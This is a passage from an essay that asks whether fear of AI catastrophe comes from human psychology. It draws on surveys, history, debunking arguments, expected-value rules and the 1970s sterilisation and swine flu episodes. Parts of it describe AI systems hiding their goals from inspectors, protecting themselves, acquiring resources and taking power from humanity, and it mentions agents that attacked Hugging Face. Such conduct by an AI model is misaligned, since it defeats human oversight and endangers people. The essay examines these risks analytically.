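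This is the strongest evidence of a pattern of needless alarm, but the alarm is about children's habits and morals. Orben explains it largely by the incentives of politicians and researchers, which doesn't require an evolved fear of predators. Overpopulation doesn't belong in the cycle because it isn't a technology, and AI belongs only in part. Parents who worry about chatbots and homework fit it well, but several of the people most afraid of extinction work with AI systems every day, so unfamiliarity can't explain their fear.

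### A survey of beliefs about the end of the world

Matthew Billet, who did the research at the University of British Columbia, studied what people believe about the end of the world. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Billet and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 participants in Canada and the United States. After publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan, they gave the questionnaire to 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people without a religion.

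The questionnaire measures five things. After completing it, each participant read about a randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including AI). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much harm they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. The results below come from Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) and UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, except those on personal control, which come from Billet's interview in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026).

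| Dimension | What it measures | How people who score high respond to global risks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | See more severe risks, support extreme action |
| Human causes | Whether people will bring it about | See more severe risks, support extreme action |
| Divine causes | Whether God or another supernatural force will | Give less support to extreme action |
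| Personal control | How much influence the person has over it | Tolerate more risk, if they also expect a utopia |
| Emotional tone | Whether the end will be good or bad | Tolerate more risk, yet support extreme action |

Nearly a third of the American sample expected the world to end in their lifetime. The opposite results for human and divine causes make sense, because someone who thinks people are destroying the climate has a reason to pay to stop them, while someone who thinks God has fixed the date would be spending money to obstruct God. The last row is odder, since one might expect people who look forward to the end to do nothing about the risks. Petrova reports that the researchers found it puzzling too.

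The patterns remained after Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories. But they surveyed people at only one point in time, so the study can't show that beliefs about the end of the world cause the responses. They also deliberately recruited people from particular religious groups, so the figure of a third is at best a rough estimate for the country. It is roughly in line with other polls. Torres (2017) cites a 2010 Pew survey in which 41 per cent of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050.

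### One root or several?

Billet and colleagues measured what people believe and how they respond, but not where the beliefs came from. Their results still count against the simplest version of McKenzie's account, in which an overactive sense of danger produces every belief in catastrophe. If that were true, people who expect a catastrophe ought to want protection from it. Those who expect humans to cause the end of the world do want protection, but those who expect a divine end want it less, and evangelicals and Muslims in the survey tended to see the end as a step towards something better.

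McKenzie could answer that a single tendency makes people expect catastrophe and that their religion then affects how they respond, just as two patients with the same infection may behave differently if one trusts doctors and the other trusts prayer. The survey doesn't rule this out. But people without a religion thought, on average, that the end was further away than religious people did, which is harder for him to explain. If everyone had a fixed tendency to expect catastrophe, people who gave up religious expectations of the end should have expected it just as soon from other causes, such as nuclear war or AI.

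A better test would compare different fears in the same people. If the fears share a psychological cause, people who expect the Second Coming soon should also be more likely to fear overpopulation and AI than others of the same age, education and politics. Without such evidence, the best available check is how well each proposed cause fits each case.

| Proposed cause | Millerites | Overpopulation | AI |
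|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to bad news | Poorly, since believers thought the news was good | Fairly well, for the spread of the fear | Fairly well, for the spread of the fear |
| Over-detection of threats | Poorly | Weakly, since the danger was remote | Weakly, for the same reason |
| Comfort and meaning | Very well | Poorly | Partly |
| Unfamiliar technology | Not at all | Not at all | Partly, but not for those who build it |

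No row fits all three cases well. The fears probably have several causes, in a different mixture for each, rather than a shared root. Anyone making the comparison argument therefore still has to explain the likeness between the fears case by case.

### Is the fear of technological doom old?

If fears of catastrophe came from an evolved trait, they should appear in every century. Ben Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that popular fear of a technological apocalypse is only about a hundred years old. He finds none in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. Even when trains, factories and electric light began changing ordinary life around the 1860s, the nearest equivalent was the "coal question", the worry that Britain's coal would run out and its industry would stop. Intellectuals discussed this calmly and the public took little notice.

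In his account, the First World War changed that. Machine guns and trucks had made industrial-scale killing possible, and people reasoned that the next weapons would be worse. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that aircraft would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. After 1945 people feared one technology at a time and expected it to cause catastrophe within their lifetimes. Palladium estimates that the public loses interest in each of these catastrophes if it hasn't happened within twenty or thirty years.

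Other writers roughly agree on the period but not on the date. According to Dein's summary, Kyle thinks that stories about the end of the world were mainly religious until the beginning of the twentieth century. *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* dates the turn from optimism to pessimism about technology to the middle of that century, although it mostly discusses philosophers. In *Terminal Visions* (1982), the historian W. Warren Wagar surveyed some three hundred works of fiction about the end of the world and found that most of the disasters had natural causes in works written before 1914 and human causes in later ones.

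There are earlier examples, however. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the inventor destroys the mate he is building for his creature because their descendants might threaten the human species. Samuel Butler warned in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that machines would evolve to dominate people, and urged his readers to destroy them all. In *The War in the Air* (1908), H. G. Wells described civilisation collapsing after a world war fought from the air. In *The World Set Free*, published a few months before war began in 1914, he described cities ruined by atomic bombs. Wells was very widely read, so Palladium exaggerates when it treats the idea as new to the public after the war. But readers who enjoy a novel about a catastrophe don't necessarily expect one, and no politician before 1914 seems to have made the idea a theme as Baldwin did.

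The public had panicked about other secular disasters. In 1910 newspapers reported that the Earth would pass through the tail of Halley's Comet, which contained a poisonous gas, and that one French astronomer thought the gas might end all life. Some people blocked their keyholes and others bought "comet pills". The idea that humanity could die out for good is older. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, trace it to the Enlightenment, because most religious traditions describe an upheaval that some people survive.

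Landau-Taylor's date therefore seems about right for a mass fear of technology with political consequences, though not for the idea. This is a problem for McKenzie, because something constant can't by itself explain a change. The human taste for sugar is ancient, but people ate far more sugar in the nineteenth century than in the sixteenth because plantations had made it cheap. Likewise, an ancient readiness to expect catastrophe might need new weapons to set it off. That position is sensible, but it means the fear was partly a response to real weapons, and people began to fear industrial war after they had seen one.

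### How likely and how important people think extinction is

Some of the third of Americans who expect the world to end in their lifetime mean extinction, Billet told DW, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia. People give much lower figures when asked specifically about human extinction. Coleman and colleagues ran five studies between 2022 and 2024, one in China and four in the United States.

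| Study | Participants | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, United States | 185 | Asked how likely and how bad extinction would be |
| 1b, China | 143 | Asked the same in Mandarin |
| 2, United States | 251 | Had people rank extinction against seven other issues |
| 3, United States | 1,000 | Asked half of them first about the death of one city |
| 4, United States | 568 | Trained some in weighing probability against harm |

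Between 66 and 70 per cent of the participants in the first three studies said that extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad. The median American put its probability at 5 per cent in both July 2022 and March 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release, though these samples were small. The median Chinese answer was 15 per cent, but the difference between the countries could be due to chance. In a survey of 80 experts on extinction risks, the median was 6 per cent for the century.

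Participants gave reducing the risk of extinction a fairly low priority, and their answers don't suggest that they felt doomed. They ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The median American in the first study thought that extinction would need to be 30 per cent likely before preventing it deserved to be society's highest priority. Yet 63 per cent of the same group had agreed that it should be the highest priority when the question mentioned nothing else. Depending on which question they cite, people could use this study to argue that the public is panicking or that it is complacent.

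### Biases against alarm

People who appeal to human psychology against AI warnings tend to mention only the biases that exaggerate danger, but others, such as optimism bias, make people underestimate it. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 American students to compare their own chances of various events with their classmates'. On average they thought themselves less likely to develop a drinking problem and more likely to own a home, which can't be true of the whole class. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their risk of 80 misfortunes, told them the true average for each, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate. Punit Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that this method could produce the same result even in perfectly rational people, so Weinstein's finding is more secure than Sharot's.

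Optimism bias is about a person's own life and may not extend to humanity. Many people expect to do well themselves while their country gets worse. Someone could be optimistic about her own health and still believe a forecast of mass famine, particularly if the famine is expected in another country, such as India.

Disaster researchers also describe a normalcy bias, a tendency to interpret signs of danger as part of ordinary life. In a demonstration published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley left students in a room to fill in a questionnaire and then blew smoke through a vent in the wall. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. Only 10 per cent did when they were with two people who had been secretly told to ignore it. The rest went on writing for six minutes, coughing and waving the smoke away. Students who hadn't reported it later said they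 had taken it for steam or fumes from the air conditioning, and two had thought it was a truth gas to make them answer honestly.

People can therefore be bad at responding to signs of danger, depending heavily on who they are with. A student who would have raised the alarm alone sat still because the people next to him looked calm. Other people's reactions could also raise or lower fear of AI. A newcomer to an office where everyone is frightened may become frightened too, while a sound warning may seem odd where nobody appears worried.

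A third bias is insensitivity to scale. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Most people seem to picture one bird covered in oil and base the amount on that image. People may also fail to imagine the scale of human extinction, which would kill more than 8,000 times as many people as the destruction of a city of one million.

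Coleman and colleagues tested something close to this in their third study. They asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in such a city would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Then they asked all the participants the same question about humanity. Those who had thought about the city first set a much lower threshold for extinction, with a median of 9.5 per cent against 20 per cent for the others. Evidently the others hadn't fully taken in the size of the loss. But the lower threshold made no difference to how people divided resources between preventing extinction and dealing with ordinary problems such as healthcare. Their priorities may rest on something else, such as a conviction that people suffering now come first.

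In the fourth study, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. The researchers expected this training to make them take extinction more seriously. Instead, the trained group's median estimate of its likelihood was 5 per cent, against 12 per cent in the untrained group, and the two groups had the same priorities. Since such brief training more than halved the estimate, such estimates from the general public are poor evidence of deep-seated dread. They are equally poor evidence of complacency unless the correct figure is known.

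## Whether the origin of a fear shows that it is false

Even if McKenzie is right that an evolved readiness to expect doom explains the fears of the Millerites, Ehrlich's readers and the people who now fear AI, that wouldn't show that AI isn't dangerous, because people can arrive at a true belief for a bad reason.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

The German chemist August Kekulé said in 1890 that he had worked out the structure of benzene while dozing by the fire, when he dreamt of a snake biting its own tail. He concluded that benzene's six carbon atoms form a ring. Later experiments confirmed this, even though a dream is a poor source of chemistry. Rejecting the idea because it came from a dream would have been an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true only by where it came from. Philosophers of science avoid this by separating how someone thought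 of an idea from the reasons for accepting it. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, note that attempts to discredit religious belief by explaining its causes seem at first sight to confuse the two.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, coined the word "Bulverism" in the 1940s for the habit of explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is. He named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father says so only because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone's argument.

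Lewis contrasted this with checking a bank balance. If a man does his accounts and believes he has plenty of money, nobody can study his character to find out whether this is wishful thinking. They have to add up the figures. If his sum is wrong, they can ask whether hope distracted him.

Lewis's rule allows discussion of the psychology of Ehrlich's later excuses, because the death rate had already shown that his forecast was wrong. No comparable evidence has yet settled the dispute over AI. McKenzie is only partly guilty of Bulverism, since he also objects directly to Yudkowsky's view of the technology.

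A fear can also have an emotional cause and still be partly right. Palladium says that some of the people who feared for civilisation after the shock of the First World War foresaw the terror bombing of cities, although they greatly overestimated what it would achieve.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Sometimes the cause of a belief gives people a reason to doubt it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes anyone who swallows it believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you found out that someone had slipped you this pill, and that you believed in Napoleon's defeat only because of it, you should stop trusting the belief until you had looked it up.

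This is a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examines the version that philosophers use against moral beliefs, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth of the matter.
3. Therefore the person isn't justified in holding the belief.

Kahane notes that people also use this form of argument on subjects outside ethics. His conclusion is about whether the belief is justified, not whether it is true. Napoleon lost at Waterloo even if someone believes it only because of a pill. A debunking argument about AI could therefore show at most that someone has no good reason for her fear, and she might still be right.

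The first premise is easy to accept if it means only that evolution gave people the capacity to fear disasters they haven't seen. But such a capacity doesn't explain a particular belief. Evolution also gave people the ability to count, yet an accountant believes that a customer owes £340 because of the invoices. The critic needs the much stronger claim that the capacity to fear unseen disasters, rather than any reasons people have come across, explains why they believe that AI could escape human control.

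There are also objections to the step from the premises to the conclusion. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, you drop a bag of rubbish down the chute in a block of flats and believe that it has reached the bottom. You would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, but your belief is still reasonable because you know that bags rarely snag. So general knowledge may give good support to a belief that you would hold even if it were false. In "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), Roger White considered several ways of using facts about a belief's causes as grounds for doubting it, and he was sceptical that they had as much force as people suppose.

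In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova addresses the worry that evolution shaped people's values, as it shaped their eyes and ears, but did not select for true ones. She replies that a debunker has to give people a positive reason to think they are mistaken. Showing that they can't independently prove their judgement reliable is not enough, since nobody can prove that eyesight is reliable without using the senses. A critic of fears about AI should therefore produce evidence that people misjudge dangers of this type. If a fear were discredited because frightened people can't prove they are free of bias, every other opinion on the subject would be discredited too, including the critic's.

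### Fear as evidence

A likelihood ratio clarifies White's and Kahane's question. Of 1,000 imaginary worlds with advanced AI, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. If people are equally prone to panic in all of them, they might be frightened in 60 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 60 per cent of the safe ones. People would then be frightened in 60 dangerous worlds and 540 safe ones, so a world where people are frightened would have a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, the same as any other. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the fear is not evidence either way.

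A debunking argument can still change someone's mind. Suppose a woman puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent, and believes that people are frightened in 40 per cent of dangerous worlds but only 10 per cent of safe ones. Fear is then four times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, so the fear around her raises her estimate to about 31 per cent. If a psychologist convinces her that people would be equally frightened either way, she should go back to 10 per cent. The argument gives her no reason to go lower, and it doesn't weaken any separate evidence of danger she has, such as the results of an experiment.

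For fear to be a sign of safety, people would have to be more afraid in safe worlds than in dangerous ones. Jong and Visala consider a similar possibility for religion, in which a process tracks falsehood instead of merely missing the truth. The idea isn't absurd, since many people are more afraid of flying than of driving, although driving kills far more people per mile. But McKenzie offers no evidence that fear generally works this way, and the little evidence available suggests otherwise. Mazur found that publicity had little to do with whether a health warning was true, which would give publicity a likelihood ratio close to 1.

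### Whose belief the argument undermines

Suppose a man reads a series of frightening headlines and then lies awake worrying about AI. If asked why he thinks AI is dangerous, he can only say that the danger feels close. Alarming news holds people's attention whether or not it is accurate, so his dread is very weak evidence of danger, and the debunking argument works well against it. He still shouldn't infer that AI is safe, because he hasn't learned much about it yet.

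The argument also has some force against experts' opinions when people cite them without the experts' reasons. An outsider who trusts a geologist's warning about a volcano assumes that the geologist would have said something different if the instrument readings had been different. If Hinton was serious when he said that he worries because he is "mildly depressed", his remark is therefore a reason to give his opinion somewhat less weight, but it does not weaken the reasons he gives.

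Self-selection can weaken expert testimony even if no individual expert is biased. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 computer scientists are very worried about AI, and that half of them go to work on AI safety, along with one in fifty of the others. The safety field then has 50 worried researchers and 18 unworried ones, so about three-quarters of it is worried, whether or not the original 100 had good grounds for worry. The opposite happens at companies that build AI if people who expect a catastrophe refuse to join or resign, as Coxon did. Surveys of AI researchers in general, like the one Grace and colleagues ran, are less affected by this problem than a poll of either group would be.

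When people can check an argument for themselves, the psychology of the person who made it doesn't matter. For example, METR's count of the agents that attacked Hugging Face depends on records of what they did, and an anxious investigator should get the same count from those records as a cheerful one. The public can't see most of the records, so most readers still have to take METR's report partly on trust, but that trust depends on METR's honesty and care rather than its investigators' mood.

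### Judgement at every step

Critics of the AI warnings can fairly reply that the case for a catastrophe is a long chain of claims about machines that don't exist yet. Most of these claims can't be checked the way a sum can, so someone has to judge how likely each one is, and temperament can affect every judgement.

In 2021, for example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps, each assuming the ones before it, and multiplied his estimates. The table gives his figures and shows how the total would change if a slight bias had moved the first five by 10 percentage points. (He was nearly certain of the last step, so it stays the same.)

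| Step | Carlsmith | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build very capable AI agents | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some dangerous agents seek power and do great damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Humanity loses power to them almost completely | 40% | 30% | 50% |
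| This permanently ruins humanity's future | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 2% | 12% |

Few people could say with confidence whether to give the third step 40 per cent or 30. But a bias that small, repeated at each step, could make the final figure almost three times too high or less than half of what it should be.

Koon (2021), in *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking*, defends debunking arguments on the principle that people should match their confidence to how reliable their judgement is likely to be in the circumstances. In an example that philosophers often use, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then learns that the air at her altitude is thin enough to impair her reasoning without her noticing. She should lose confidence in the result even if the sum was right. A colleague on the ground could redo the calculation with a clear head,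 but nobody can assess the third step in Carlsmith's table from a similarly unimpaired position. A sceptic who thinks that people misjudge remote catastrophes is therefore entitled to treat Carlsmith's 5 per cent as much less certain than it looks.

This doesn't justify the sceptic in choosing the column with the lower figures. Yudkowsky has complained that splitting a danger into many steps tends to make it look too improbable, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 per cent, even when that step is almost certain given the earlier ones. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

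### Denial has causes too

The symmetry objection is that people who dismiss the danger also have psychological and financial motives. Alexander points out that anyone can answer a supposed bias towards fear with a supposed bias towards complacency. To know which bias to correct for, people would need to know whether they are currently too worried or not worried enough, which is the question in dispute. Companies that sell AI have a financial motive to dismiss the danger, since they would lose a great deal if governments halted AI development.

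*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) provides some evidence of how often people argue this way. It covers what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show popular with technologists, said about the risks of AI. A September 2026 revision extended the study to episode 493. Two AI language models separately broke each argument into premises and a conclusion, and a third combined their answers. Two human checkers found no invented claims in the revised results they read.

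The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Of these, 209 concerned extinction or a similar catastrophe, and 106 of the 209 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models then paired each of these optimistic conclusions with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and judged that one person could not hold both conclusions in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. For each of those 7,526 pairs, they identified the root disagreements, those that didn't follow from any earlier disagreement between the two speakers. On average, about 40 per cent of the roots concerned what causes what, 26 per cent were forecasts, 19 per cent concerned present or past facts, and only 11 per cent concerned values.

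Both sides explained each other's views psychologically, but only in ten of the 193 arguments, or about one in twenty. Six pessimists blamed complacency and denial, including researchers' reluctance to face something so unsettling. Among the optimists, two thought that a century of fiction had taught people to expect a robot takeover, and one compared the fear to a new religion. Another said that prominent men in science were afraid of losing their status to cleverer machines, which is a very clear case of Bulverism.

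The disagreement between Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who led AI research at Meta, and Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, was more typical. Truong and colleagues traced it to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards as they go, whether good AI systems could stop a rogue one, and whether the past record of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Knowing which man is more anxious wouldn't settle any of these. LeCun's argument had 15 premises to Yampolskiy's eight, so the weakness of long speculative arguments isn't limited to people who expect the worst. Across all the topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on only about half a premise more than neutral ones.

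The study covers the reasons people gave in public on one podcast, whose host chooses the guests. Truong and colleagues don't claim to know why anyone really holds a view. They found that, compared with academics, leaders of technology companies more often reached optimistic conclusions about AI's risks in general, and technical staff in industry less often reached pessimistic ones. Money, better knowledge of the systems, or the tendency of worried people to work elsewhere might explain this.

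The symmetry objection is a good answer to anyone who mentions only the other side's biases, but it doesn't make frightened people more reliable. Opposite biases don't necessarily cancel out, since one may be much stronger than the other. When two sets of football fans disagree about a penalty, both are biased, but a neutral observer watches the replay instead of assuming that the truth lies halfway between them.

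Psychology can still help people decide which premises to check. LeCun argues that social animals evolved a desire to dominate and that engineers have no reason to build one into a machine. If he is right, people may fear AI partly because they imagine it as an ambitious human, and one can check whether a given warning relies on that assumption. Some do seem to, such as the study's four pessimistic arguments about an uprising of hostile machines. A larger group of 14 relied on a different claim, that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a practical reason to protect itself and acquire resources. LeCun's point about evolution doesn't refute that claim.

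### Fear that does not change when the facts do

A psychological explanation is most convincing when researchers can vary the supposed danger and show that the fear stays the same. Some people believe that signals from mobile phones and masts give them headaches. Researchers have tested this by seating such people beside a transmitter without telling them whether it was on. In 2010, James Rubin and colleagues reviewed 46 of these experiments, with 1,175 participants in all, and found no reliable evidence that the signal caused the symptoms. Participants often felt ill when the transmitter was off, so their headaches, though real, were not evidence that the signal was harmful. This result doesn't rule out every danger from phones, because an experiment on headaches can't detect a slow-growing cancer.

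Nobody can switch the danger of AI on and off, so the available tests are weaker. One is to see whether people's estimates respond to events. In the podcast study, pessimistic conclusions became somewhat more common after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Reactions to more capable systems could explain this, but so could reactions to the news coverage. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates both earlier and later, which is hard to explain by a fixed state of dread. But someone could revise a timetable every few months without ever reconsidering whether AI would turn on people at all.

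Another test is to have the two sides examine each other's reasons. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics do this for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25 per cent to about 20, and the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1 per cent. The sceptics moved less in absolute terms, so the result is weak grounds for calling the worried group immovable. Both groups had also mostly heard arguments, and ignoring new facts would be stronger evidence of immovability.

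A fairer test would have both sides write down in advance which findings would change their estimates, and by how much. Suppose researchers train some AI systems to hide their goals, and inspectors who don't know which systems are deceptive catch them all for several years, even as the systems become far more capable. People who fear AI because it might deceive its makers should then become much less afraid. If they kept the same estimate and found a new reason for it each time, a psychological explanation of their fear would be much more plausible. A psychological explanation of the sceptics' confidence would also be much more plausible if the inspectors kept missing the deceptive systems and the sceptics didn't raise their estimates.

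## How to act when most alarms may be false

Most houses never burn down, so a family that insures its home against fire will probably get nothing back for its premiums, but few people would call the family foolish. Similarly, someone can believe that a warning is probably a false alarm and still have good reason to act on it.

### A rule for acting on a warning

The decision depends on the probability that the danger is real (p), the share of the risk that the action would remove (r), the loss if the harm came (L) and the cost of acting (C). Acting pays on average when

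p × r × L > C.

If an action means a certain loss of 2 but halves the risk of losing 100, it is worth taking when p × 0.5 × 100 is more than 2, where p is the probability that the alarm is true. This holds when p is above 4 per cent, so someone who is 95 per cent sure that the alarm is false should still act, but someone who is 97 per cent sure should not. The smoke detector principle applies the same arithmetic to instincts.

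The answer changes a great deal if the remedy itself does harm or works badly. The loss in this table is always 100.

| Remedy | Cost | Harm it does | Share of risk removed | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and fairly effective | 2 | 0 | 50% | 4% |
| The same, with side effects | 2 | 3 | 50% | 10% |
| Cheap but nearly useless | 2 | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| Nearly useless, with side effects | 2 | 3 | 10% | 50% |

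A person could therefore be right to support the first remedy and oppose the last without changing her mind about the danger.

Someone unsure of the probability can use its average to decide whether to act now. If p is equally likely to be 1 or 15 per cent, the average is 8 per cent, and the first remedy is still worthwhile, with an average gain of 2 (0.08 × 50 − 2). Someone who could learn the true figure first would act only if it was 15 per cent, and would gain 2.75 on average. Learning the figure is therefore worth up to 0.75, provided the answer arrives in time.

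Even a real danger may not justify acting if nobody knows whether the remedy works. If an action is equally likely to halve a risk or to increase it by half, its average effect on the risk is zero, and no probability of danger can justify taking it.

The rule also adds up gains and losses as if they all fell to the same people, as they do for the family with the insurance policy. When a government forces an operation on one person to benefit others, a favourable total doesn't show that the government had the right to do so.

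### Sterilisation in India and birth limits in China

India had run a national family planning programme since 1952. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. Her son Sanjay made sterilisation one of his causes. State governments gave sterilisation quotas to officials, including teachers, who could lose pay if they didn't bring in enough people. In Delhi, people whose homes the authorities had demolished could qualify for a new plot by being sterilised. According to Demsas, officials sometimes required sterilisation for ration cards too.

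Doctors sterilised about 2.7 million people in the financial year 1975–76 and 8.3 million in 1976–77. The Shah Commission, which later investigated the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, partly because of public anger over the campaign, and the number of sterilisations fell to under a million the following year.

The campaign could hardly have prevented a famine in the 1970s. Even if each of those 11 million operations had prevented a birth by 1981, India's population of 683 million would have been only about 1.6 per cent larger without them. So r was close to zero, and the campaign would have failed the test even if Ehrlich had been right about the famine.

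China's leaders began pressing couples to have only one child in 1979 and kept the policy, with many exceptions, until 2015. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them under pressure from officials. The Chinese government later claimed that its birth policies had prevented 400 million births. Demographers such as Wang Feng and Yong Cai dispute this, because the average number of children per woman had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to under three by 1979. That fall happened during an earlier campaign that was also coercive in places but allowed two children or more.

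Foreign governments and agencies helped to pay for population programmes in India and China, and sometimes pushed for them. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson released food aid to India a little at a time, partly to make its government do more about farming and birth control. The World Bank and Sweden began funding an Indian population project in 1972, and the bank's president, Robert McNamara, praised the government's determination when he visited during the Emergency. The United Nations Population Fund gave China about $50 million in the early 1980s. The first United Nations Population Award, in 1983, went jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's birth planning.

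McKenzie says the two countries' governments adopted Ehrlich's ideas, but historians give more complicated accounts. Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), describes an international network of foundations, officials and population experts that had promoted birth control in poor countries since well before *The Population Bomb*. Emma Tarlo's *Unsettling Memories* (2003), based on records and interviews in Delhi, puts more weight on local officials with quotas to fill and on a trade in which people paid poorer men to be sterilised in their place.

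In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that Song Jian, a missile scientist, played a leading role in China's adoption of a one-child limit. In her account, he came across European mathematical work inspired by *The Limits to Growth* and used similar methods to argue that China needed the limit. Some Chinese scholars reply that senior leaders had decided on it before Song's projections reached them. On either account, Ehrlich's book was at most one influence among many, and general alarm about population probably contributed much more.

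Ehrlich can still be criticised for what he recommended. He wrote in *The Population Bomb* that when an Indian minister proposed sterilising all men with three or more children, the United States should have pressed India to go ahead. Demsas notes that he wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

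American officials faced a more ordinary version of the problem in early 1976, when a new influenza virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed tens of millions. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. The vaccine makers had just finished their year's production, after which they usually slaughtered the roosters that fertilised their eggs. If they did so this time, they could not start again for months.

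David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. He wrote in a memo to the health secretary that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary death. President Gerald Ford agreed, and Hansen and Tickner quote him as saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." Congress provided $135 million.

Sencer and his colleagues refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, but under the rule even a small chance would have justified vaccination. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion. If vaccination prevented half of such a loss, a $135 million programme would pay for itself on average at any probability above about 4 per cent.

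Vaccinations began on 1 October. The government suspended the programme on 16 December because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. By then about 45 million people had received the vaccine, and swine flu had not reappeared anywhere. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives an increase of about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which comes to some 450 extra cases, but says that later studies disagreed about the link. Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* reports 25 deaths, and History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons* reports more than 30. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Hansen and Tickner estimate that settlements and legal costs probably came to about as much as the federal government had spent on the programme.

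Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the next administration, commissioned a review from two Harvard professors. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), found that specialists had been too confident in theories based on very little evidence, and that health officials had been too eager to make their political superiors do the right thing. Its most useful criticism is that Sencer combined two decisions with different deadlines. The companies had to start making vaccine at once, but vaccination could wait for a further sign of the disease. Neustadt and Fineberg thought he could have tied mass vaccination to a trigger the public could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

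One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine. Sencer objected that influenza might spread faster than doctors could give the injections. The experience of 1957 gave him some support, since only about a quarter of the doses had gone to patients before the main outbreaks. But some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak.

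The injections were easier to defend than the programme's reputation suggests. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death for every two million people vaccinated, so vaccinating all 200 million or so Americans would have killed about 100. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000. If vaccination could have prevented half of those deaths, vaccinating everyone would have saved more lives than it took if the chance of a similar pandemic was above 0.3 per cent. But officials didn't know the risk of paralysis when they began, and each week without swine flu weakened the case for continuing. Ford had publicly tied himself to the programme at a televised event, which made it harder to stop.

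Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials say at the start what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. Sencer and Millar (2006) partly agree in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Millar had helped to run the programme. He and Sencer accept that the decision to begin vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone is open to serious question, but they maintain that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little.

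Hansen and Tickner's other three false positives did less harm than the swine flu programme. Regulators' reluctance to approve food irradiation, for example, had little effect on consumers, because good hygiene could also keep food safe.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

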